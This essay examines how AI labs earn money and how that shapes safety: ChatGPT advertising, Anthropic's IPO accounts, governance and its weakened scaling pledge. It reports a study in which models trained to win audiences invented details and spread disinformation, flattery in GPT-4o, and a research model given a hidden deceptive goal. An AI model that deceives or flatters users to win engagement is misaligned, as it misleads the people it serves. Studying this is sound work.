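Altman once described advertising as a "last resort", according to Storyboard18. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports that he postponed it in December 2025 so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026 and began testing ads in the United States in February. The ads appear only for users of the free version and Go, a low-cost subscription.

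OpenAI said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would label them and keep them separate from the answers, and that it would never sell users' conversations to advertisers. Users can turn off personalisation. They can also avoid advertisements by paying for a more expensive plan or, on the free plan, by accepting fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. The company also promised to put long-term value to users ahead of short-term revenue, but this is much harder for an outsider to check than whether advertisements are labelled.

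On 31 August OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that advertising had reached a run rate of $1bn in less than 200 days. Assuming steady growth, Digiday's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026) estimates that the company had probably booked only about $330m from advertisements by then. In early December the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave a run rate of $3bn, up from $2bn before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). She had calculated it from a single day, the Cyber Monday online sales, and cautioned that it would take time for that level to become normal, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*.

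Advertising revenue of $3bn a year, the Cyber Monday rate, would cover little of OpenAI's costs. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $10bn and an operating loss of $10.9bn, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. Advertising at that rate would bring in $750m a quarter, about 7% of the loss, before subtracting the cost of running the ads.

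In April 2026 OpenAI told investors that advertising would earn $2.5bn that year and $100bn by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). Investors buy shares based on such forecasts, so the company has a reason to protect its advertising growth long before the income pays for much research.

### A resignation over incentives

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on 9 February 2026, the week the ad tests began. She had worked for two years on how the company built and priced its models and on its early safety policies. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she explained her decision in an essay for The New York Times. The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted the essay as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

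Hitzig accepts that AI is expensive to run and does not think advertising is wrong in itself. She expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its rules, but she is concerned about what comes later. People have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. A company that earns money by using this information to sell things has a growing incentive to loosen its own rules. She points to Facebook, which had promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. Facebook abandoned the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes the company had presented as giving users more control had made private information public.

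She also cites reports that OpenAI already tries to increase ChatGPT's daily users, probably in part by making the model more flattering. The GPT-4o episode makes this plausible, since OpenAI looked at usage when it tested the update. But the company attributes the flattery to a combination of training changes, and nothing it has published links those changes to a target for daily users.

Facebook is only one company, and OpenAI may not behave as it did. ChatGPT's users can move to a rival more easily than members of a social network can leave their friends, which gives OpenAI a reason to keep its promises. But users can only react to breaches they notice, and they would notice an unlabelled advertisement sooner than a model that gradually became better at keeping them talking.

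OpenAI reported in March that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. This is some evidence against the critics, but it covers less than two months, and OpenAI chose the measures. User tests had also looked favourable before the April 2025 release. *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that consumers in a panel surveyed by the research firm Forrester were mostly willing to put up with advertisements in return for free access, but disliked any blurring of information and paid promotion.

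That line may become harder to draw. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* reports that OpenAI said in August it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that OpenAI began testing agents sponsored by businesses in September. An agent sponsored by a shop could give advice that suits the shop without breaking OpenAI's rule about ChatGPT's own answers. Both changes came within eight months of the first test, though neither proves that OpenAI has broken a promise.

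The best argument for advertising is that it funds access for people who can't pay. Hitzig takes this seriously, noting that the most expensive chatbot subscriptions cost $200 to $250 a month. She suggests that businesses that use AI to replace paid work could pay a surcharge to fund free access, much as American telephone companies pay into a fund for rural customers. If OpenAI keeps advertising, she would like an independent board with binding power over the use of conversations, or a trust that holds users' data and has a legal duty to act in their interests.

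### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its chatbot would carry no advertisements. *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would look for the cause, such as stress or bad habits, but one with advertising would also have a reason to consider whether the user might buy something.

Anthropic argues that even advertisements outside the answers are a problem, because they give a company a reason to make conversations longer and more frequent, while the most useful conversation may be a short one. OpenAI's rule that advertisers cannot influence answers does not remove this incentive, since the company can still earn more from a model that people find hard to stop using.

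Refusing advertisements costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, and Hitzig points out that Claude has only a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. The refusal was also good publicity in a month when both companies ran Super Bowl commercials. As with Anthropic's position on slowing research, the stated reasons may be sound, but they also suit the company. Anthropic has left itself room to change course, saying it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the decision.

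When OpenAI announced its plans to put advertisements in ChatGPT, Google had them in the AI summaries above its search results but not in its Gemini chatbot, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Google's existing advertising business brought in $265bn a year, so it could wait before adding them to Gemini.

### Subscriptions, usage fees and advertising compared

Laboratories earn most of their money from customers in three ways, and each gives them different reasons to change a model.

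| | Subscription | Usage fee | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The user | Usually a business or software developer | The advertiser |
| Effect of one more message | Costs computing, earns nothing extra | Earns a fee | May show another advertisement |
| What keeps income coming | Users renew | The work is worth the bill | People keep returning, and some buy |
| Likely distortion | Flattery that encourages renewal | Longer output than the task needs | Longer conversations, steering towards purchases |

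A model might be able to answer a question in either one reply or five. A subscriber pays the same either way, so the laboratory uses less computing if the model answers in one. With a usage fee, five replies earn about five times as much, but a business customer can compare the bill with the results and move to a cheaper supplier. With advertising, the laboratory also earns more from five replies, but the user has no bill to check. Asianet Newsable cites an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that about 26% of ChatGPT's responses carried an advertisement in August. At that rate, one reply would show 0.26 advertisements on average and five would show 1.3. The actual difference is probably smaller, because ChatGPT shows advertisements mainly when people seem ready to buy something.

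Subscriptions still give a company a reason to make its chatbot flatter users, who may well renew because it makes them feel good. Usage fees from businesses look safest on this problem, because a business that pays for working software has less use for flattery and can test whether the software works.

The three kinds of income also affect how easily a laboratory can withhold a new model. If only one laboratory withholds a model, businesses that pay by usage may be the first customers to leave. Advertising income depends on audience size, so a laboratory with a large and loyal audience could keep earning from an older, well-tested model and use the profit to pay for research it doesn't sell. However, OpenAI's decision in December 2025 to postpone advertising suggests that it did not assume its audience would stay.

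Usage fees carry a different risk, because the customer may want the model to influence somebody else. For example, a shop that pays for sales copy wants people to buy, and those people are harmed if the copy is misleading.

### Models trained to win customers, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models to win over an audience. They used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive and to stay true to the source material.

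For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two competing messages. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 different people, who each commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Finally, a larger model, GPT-4o, checked new messages for several kinds of harm.

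The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made the messages no more persuasive.

| Setting and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages flagged, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
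| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; unsafe encouragement: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; unsafe encouragement: 1.0% to 1.4% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model invented a silicone case for a sports watch. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from the article's "at least 78" to 80. The audience could not have known that either detail was false.

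The clearest result is for Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled and three rounds of checking gave almost the same figure. Other increases are much less certain. Llama's misrepresentation rose 14% in relative terms, but that is only about three more pitches per thousand, and in two of the three rounds the checker flagged exactly the same share before and after training. Deception also did not always rise with success, since Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading while winning almost nothing, and Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

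The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the figures come from different models, the first from Llama and the second from Qwen. Qwen gained only 2.4% in votes with this training method, so the trade-off is less neat than the abstract makes it look.

The labels are also broad. The disinformation test flagged any number missing from the source, so it would count a true figure the model knew as disinformation. The populism test looked for phrases such as "take back", which may be divisive without being deceptive. Human reviewers who checked 100 examples mostly agreed with the automated labels but found several cases of unsafe encouragement that GPT-4o had missed.

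El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The messages again became more persuasive. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. The harm therefore depends a good deal on the audience used in training, and a simulated audience may not resemble a real one. The first audience, for example, included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

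When 38 people compared product descriptions, they chose the trained Llama's 56.2% of the time, close to its result in the simulation. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more attractive to humans, but it does not show that people preferred the false ones or would have bought anything.

Each training run took one or two hours on a single chip, so an ordinary business could do this kind of training without help from a frontier laboratory. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's paid service, OpenAI refused the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

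The experiment left out most of the consequences that dishonest sellers face. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims. The simulated customers also never received the goods, so a false claim that won a sale could not lead to a refund, a bad review or a lawsuit.

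## Anthropic's accounts and stock-market listing

Usage fees brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). These fees give a laboratory less reason to flatter people than subscriptions or advertising do. The company also claims that selling its models helps to make AI safer. Outsiders can now check part of that claim, because Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could list on the stock market in November 2026.

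### The case for selling

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI and wanted their own company to put safety first. They believe safety researchers need to study the most advanced models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 project in which Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger worked on a version of Claude with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to find out whether a common training method would remove the deception. The same test on a weak model might reveal little, because a stronger one could be better at hiding its goal.

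Frontier models cost billions to train, and sales help pay for them. A company with leading models may also have more influence over industry standards and laws. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic said in 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place".

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argues that safety also attracts customers. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he thinks businesses want models they can easily control and understand, the same qualities the world needs to avoid disaster. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* argues that supporting regulation and inviting scrutiny also helps Anthropic hire and keep the best researchers, on whom its income depends.

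The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* points out that Anthropic wants more powerful models to make AI safer, but such models are also more likely to behave dangerously. The argument holds only if safety research keeps up. Anthropic warned investors that capabilities may improve faster than its safety work because it increasingly uses AI to speed up its own research, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

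### What customers pay for

Amodei is probably right about some kinds of safety. A bank that lets Claude edit its records wants a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete files or invent figures. The bank has much less reason to pay to protect other people. A filter that stops a model from helping make biological weapons costs money and sometimes blocks a legitimate scientist's question, and most of the people it protects are not customers. A model that obeys its user perfectly could also be more useful to a criminal.

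According to Observer, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on connecting their own software to language models. The estimate fits Amodei's claim but doesn't prove it, since many of those businesses may have chosen Claude because it writes good software.

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew by only about 45% in the third. thezvi attributes much of the slowdown to models that compared badly with OpenAI's, although business may also be slower in summer. If he is right, customers care a great deal about capability and will switch to a rival that offers more.

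Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus that new models drive customers' usage, so it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. This is good evidence for the critics' main argument that a company which relies on sales will gradually change its mission to suit them. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) adds that high costs push Anthropic to turn individual users into advocates for Claude at work, even though the company admits that nobody fully understands how regular use affects mental health.

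Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed actions by the company that he found hard to reconcile with its mission, including an in-house chip team, $500bn of computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied with a list of safety decisions that had been costly for Anthropic, including aggressive filtering of biological questions, the delayed release of its Mythos model, a dispute with the US defence department and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. thezvi agrees that these decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports another example from the prospectus, a delay in training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

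Both lists can be accurate, because Anthropic has given up some sales for safety reasons while growing its overall business very quickly.

### What the accounts show

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. The table uses figures from these filings and an earlier draft.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
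| Revenue | $4.6bn | $16.3bn | $33.2bn |
| Computing and infrastructure | $7.3bn | $8.9bn | $18.8bn |
| Operating loss | $8.1bn | $0.7bn | about $1.3bn |
| Net loss | $42bn | $80.7bn | $104bn |
| Non-cash charge within the net loss | $34.3bn | $72.4bn | $94.3bn |

The non-cash charge mainly reflects the rising value of Anthropic's convertible notes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Excluding this charge, the first-half loss was $8.3bn. Only $0.7bn of that was operating loss, and the rest came from other non-operating items.

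Sales covered 36% of operating costs in 2025 and 96% in the first half of 2026. The claim that customers fund Anthropic's research is therefore fairly accurate now, but until recently investors paid for most of it.

Anthropic's customers also pay far more than it costs to serve them. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) calculates that the company spent $2.4bn on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and at least $5.9bn on computing for training, research and internal use.

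By 30 June Anthropic had raised $141.1bn and still had $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments. It had only $20.3bn at the end of 2025, so most of the money was new and the company had had little time to spend it.

#### Safety spending

Anthropic gave no figure for spending on safety research in its draft prospectus, but warned that this research competes with model development for money, computing and skilled staff. According to a company blog post reported by The Indian Express, safety work received 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one sample week in July, and 12% of the computing power used for research done by AI itself.

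If the 6% applied to the whole $5.9bn, safety research used about $360m of computing in six months, or roughly 2% of revenue. This estimate is very rough because it leaves out salaries, relies on a single week that Anthropic chose, and uses the company's definition of safety work, which may be broader or narrower than an outsider's.

At that rate, the cash Anthropic held in June could pay for safety computing for well over a century. Anthropic needs sales on something like the present scale to train frontier models, but it could fund the safety research on them with far less. Its case therefore depends on whether its safety researchers need to work at a company that builds those models.

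### The listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company sold them at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 it had announced nine days earlier, and raised $81.3bn. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*, the company would have been worth $1.405tn at $78 a share, counting shares that employees and others have a right to receive. At $83, the same shares would be worth about $1.5tn. Anthropic's valuation in May was $965bn.

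The shares opened at $111.50, a third above the offer price of $83. The gain went to the people who had bought at the offer price, and Anthropic received none of it.

Anthropic never has to repay its $79.4bn share of the proceeds. It would keep the full amount even if it withheld a model and its share price halved, although its employees would be poorer and its next share sale would raise less. Shareholders therefore influence a laboratory mainly through the money it still needs from them.

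Anthropic told investors that a listing could also give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). Google, Broadcom and AMD tie some of their funding for the company to its use of their chips.

### How much computing Anthropic has promised to buy

Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because the company signed more contracts during the autumn and partly because the totals include different things.

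| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About $450bn | Cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, from a draft prospectus |
| $518bn | Expected spending with six partners over about ten years, from a draft prospectus |
| $542bn to $567bn | $417bn of agreements plus $125bn to $150bn of reserved capacity |
| About $800bn | Press tallies that include conditional deals, some at their maximum value |
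| $900.9bn | Purchase commitments and leases running to 2045, from the amendment of 10 November |

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* lists $111.1bn for Google, $110bn for Amazon, $31.4bn for Microsoft, $161.2bn for equipment leases related to Broadcom, up to $84.5bn for Elon Musk's xAI and more than $20bn for AMD, which add up to about $518bn. The first four make up 80% of the total, the same share that Anthropic said it could not cancel or must pay regardless of use. Anthropic could largely cancel the xAI deal with 90 days' notice. An early Reuters report, published in The Korea Times as *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), gave the $518bn as spending for the coming year, but the contracts run for much longer.

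The Wall Street Journal's $450bn total appears to leave out the Broadcom leases and include smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) gives the third total, relaying figures from Fortune.

The tallies of about $800bn include money that Anthropic may never have to pay. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions against treating the best-known tally, $807bn, as a fixed liability, because it mixes firm commitments with potential spending.

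The total of $900.9bn is the most authoritative, because it comes from Anthropic's own table of obligations. Eight days earlier, the company had put the total at $895.4bn. According to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), that figure left out another $150bn to $175bn that the company might pay under deals without a fixed price, which would take the total above $1tn.

The yearly bill matters more than the total when a company's sales are weak. Anthropic owes $70.7bn in the year to September 2027. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of about $103bn a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's run rate was $81bn at the end of October.

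### Why fixed commitments make lost sales more dangerous

An imaginary laboratory has $100bn of revenue, $60bn of computing costs and $30bn of other costs, so it makes a profit of $10bn. If its sales fall by a fifth and it can cut its computing costs by a fifth too, it still makes $2bn. If it has promised to pay the full $60bn, it loses $10bn.

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon commit it to minimum payments for years ahead, and if it uses less than the minimum, it must pay the difference. Its customers have made few such commitments, so its income could shrink within months while those costs stay fixed. The Korea Times reports that many of the largest customers can cut their spending or leave at any time, and that two customers provided nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025.

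Some of Anthropic's funding also becomes more expensive if sales fall short. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic can pay some of its lease bills by issuing up to $42bn of convertible notes to Broadcom. UA.News reports that the interest rate is normally 9%, but rises to 13% if revenue misses agreed targets. On the full $42bn, annual interest would rise from $3.8bn to $5.5bn. Broadcom could then also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, at other shareholders' expense.

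Suppliers share the risk, although Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) quotes an investor who calls them the "biggest guaranteed winners". In October a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance $63bn of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic to lease, and Broadcom has guaranteed part of the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying with $60bn outstanding, and the lenders could sell the equipment for only $20bn, Broadcom would have to pay them $23.5bn to bring their total to $43.5bn, or 72.5% of the debt. The lenders would lose the remaining $16.5bn.

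### How long the cash would last

The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- Anthropic raises no new money, and banks refuse to lend to it.
- It pays $70.7bn for computing and other commitments in the first year and $103bn a year after that.
- Other costs come to $15bn a year. In the third quarter of 2026 they ran at about $30bn a year, but resellers' fees would disappear with the sales, and share-based pay uses no cash.
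- It starts with either the $131.7bn it had in June, or $237bn, which adds the proceeds of the listing and the $26bn private sale to suppliers.

| Scenario | Starting cash | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| All sales stop | $131.7bn | 17 months |
| All sales stop | $237bn | 27 months |
| All sales stop, and Anthropic sheds half its computing bill after a year | $237bn | 3.3 years |
| Sales fall to half their third-quarter level | $237bn | 3.2 years |

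In the first row, Anthropic pays $85.7bn in the first year and has $46bn left. Its bills are then $118bn a year, so the $46bn lasts just under five months.

Salaries alone would use up the June cash far more slowly. If each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees received $1m a year in cash, like the average employee at OpenAI's London office, the money would last about 25 years.

These estimates are probably too pessimistic for the second year, because suppliers will still be building some of the capacity then. They may be too optimistic for later years, because the $103bn covers only the five largest deals.

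If Anthropic withheld one model, it could usually keep selling its older ones, and with $237bn it could afford to do this for a good while. A long period without growth would be harder. If revenue stayed at $81bn a year while computing cost $103bn and everything else $30bn, the company would fall about $52bn short each year. Its contracts make sense only if sales keep rising, which gives it a reason to keep releasing better models even without pressure from investors.

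Anthropic might reduce its bills by letting another company use its spare chips. This would be fairly easy if only Anthropic had stopped selling, since its rivals would want the chips. If a law stopped every laboratory from selling at once, Anthropic's customers could not move to a competitor, but hardly anyone would want to rent the chips. Other laboratories with large fixed commitments would be in the same position.

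### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must also weigh the interests of people affected by the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, which separate ownership from control.

| Holder | Shares | Power |
|---|---|---|
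| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Class T | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| The seven founders | One Class F share | Has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Employees other than founders | Class E | Votes on certain limited matters |
| Public shareholders | Class A | One vote per share |
| Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Class N | Generally has no vote |

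The Trust is an independent body meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust does not run the company and cannot dismiss Amodei directly. However, it can replace most of the directors with people who would dismiss him.

The founders decide by majority how to vote their Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the votes, no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. If they cannot form a majority, the share generally follows the votes of Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

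Anthropic added the founders' share to the prospectus in a later amendment and set no date for it to expire, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). thezvi concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Employees receive their Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says that public shareholders have "zero voice" and must trust the founders to do the right thing. This is a slight exaggeration, because Class A shares carry 49.9% of the general vote, and their holders could decide a question that split the founders. But public shareholders cannot outvote united founders, who also own many Class A shares.

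#### Does this protect costly safety decisions?

If Anthropic's founders wanted to withhold a model, they would have strong protection against shareholders, even if doing so cost billions of dollars in sales. Shareholders who objected could not replace the board or outvote the founders, and suppliers who own Class N shares could not vote on the decision at all. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic also warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt its finances and share price. Investors would therefore find it hard to argue that they had not been told.

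It does not stop customers from moving to a rival, or employees from leaving if their shares lose value. Anthropic must also honour its contracts with suppliers, however anyone votes.

The case is harder if the founders want to release a model that the Trust considers dangerous. The Trust could appoint new directors to stop them, but if thezvi is right, the founders could overrule it with the employees' support. Even if they couldn't, many of the staff might follow the founders out of the company, which is the problem that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing could not happen there, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with the company while it was designing the Trust, thought it could happen at Anthropic too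 (TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*).

The founders also have a financial interest in the outcome. Each holds about 243 million Class A shares, according to Financial Express, whose figures include some options and, for Amodei, shares he only votes on others' behalf. At $83 a share, each holding is worth about $20bn, so a 10% fall in the price would cost each founder $2bn on paper. They have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity, so each would personally bear about $400m of that loss. The pledge considerably weakens the profit motive, but a founder who hopes to do good with the donated shares still has a reason to want a high share price.

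Anthropic's directors, unlike OpenAI's, must balance the mission against shareholders' interests even in safety decisions. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. In practice, Anthropic's safety decisions depend mostly on what the seven founders want.

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, that arrangement ends after a further 450 days, when Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. Public shareholders would then decide general votes, while the Trust would normally keep choosing most of the directors. Directors would serve staggered three-year terms, so hostile shareholders could not replace all the elected directors in a single year.

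## Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's founders can withhold a model even if shareholders object, but the company has become less willing to promise to do so. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, and pledged to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one company stopped while others continued.

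### The 2023 policy

Anthropic (2023) focused on disasters directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without people. Before training such a model, Anthropic would need security that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to break. It would deploy the model only if expert testers tried and failed to get dangerous help from it.

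Anthropic planned to test for the next level every three months, and also whenever a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. This measure combines the computing used in training with improvements in method. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still about a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of about 1.5 below that level.

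Anthropic promised to pause training and investigate if the alarm went off before the next level's safeguards were ready. It could resume once it had shown that the alarm was false and written better tests, or once the safeguards were in place. It also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". Customers would have kept the models they already had, so a pause would have hurt Anthropic's growth before it reduced existing revenue by much.

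Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency" in which, for example, a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it.

Anthropic widened the exception in 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that the second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have pressed the US government to regulate. It put the exception in a footnote, while the opening of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many readers thought the commitment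 was binding, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct them.

### The February 2026 rewrite

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Anthropic will "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | No general promise to pause |
| If rivals are less careful | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | The main reason not to commit alone |
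| Stronger safeguards for future models | Anthropic must have them | Partly recommendations to the whole industry |
| Finances | Managed so that a pause is possible | Not among the governance commitments |
| Public reporting | Test results, where possible | A risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises to delay, but only in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and no competitor will soon have a similar model. In the second, all competitors with such models can show that they have catastrophic risk under control, and Anthropic must then do at least as well. The first promise lapses once Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead, so a rival that catches up during a delay can end that delay.

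Both promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, which in the February version meant models able to compress two years of AI progress into one. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon might fall well short of that, so neither promise would cover it. Anthropic instead commits to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections against this danger, whatever other companies do.

Anthropic has kept revising the text. In April, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the two promises did not cover. This is much weaker than the 2023 wording, because a company can consider a pause and decide against it.

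Other revisions gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, the power to request an outside review of the risk reports. But Anthropic also reduced the number of employees who must receive the unredacted reports, from all staff with regular clearance to a minimum of 200, about 4% of its workforce by the autumn.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reading

Anthropic (2026) thought the original policy had partly worked. The policy had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months. Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost.

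Anthropic expected the higher levels to be much harder, for several reasons. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and a report by the research organisation RAND described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

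The uncertainty about tests explains why Anthropic struggled to persuade governments, but not why it could not pause, since it had applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases anyway. Impossible safeguards are a more serious problem, because a pledge to wait for them could mean stopping for years. But Anthropic had made the pledge for the very case in which it could not meet its own requirements.

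Williams and Freund also report an argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. On 10 February 2026, for example, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out. When it rewrote the policy two weeks later, it removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. The company may have been removing a bad incentive, or it may have moved a threshold that it was about to cross. In its favour, it published a report on the model's sabotage risks even though it did not think the old rules required one.

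Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think no laboratory's safety promises are worth much. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read an early draft of the policy and said Anthropic had moved into "triage mode" because ways of measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

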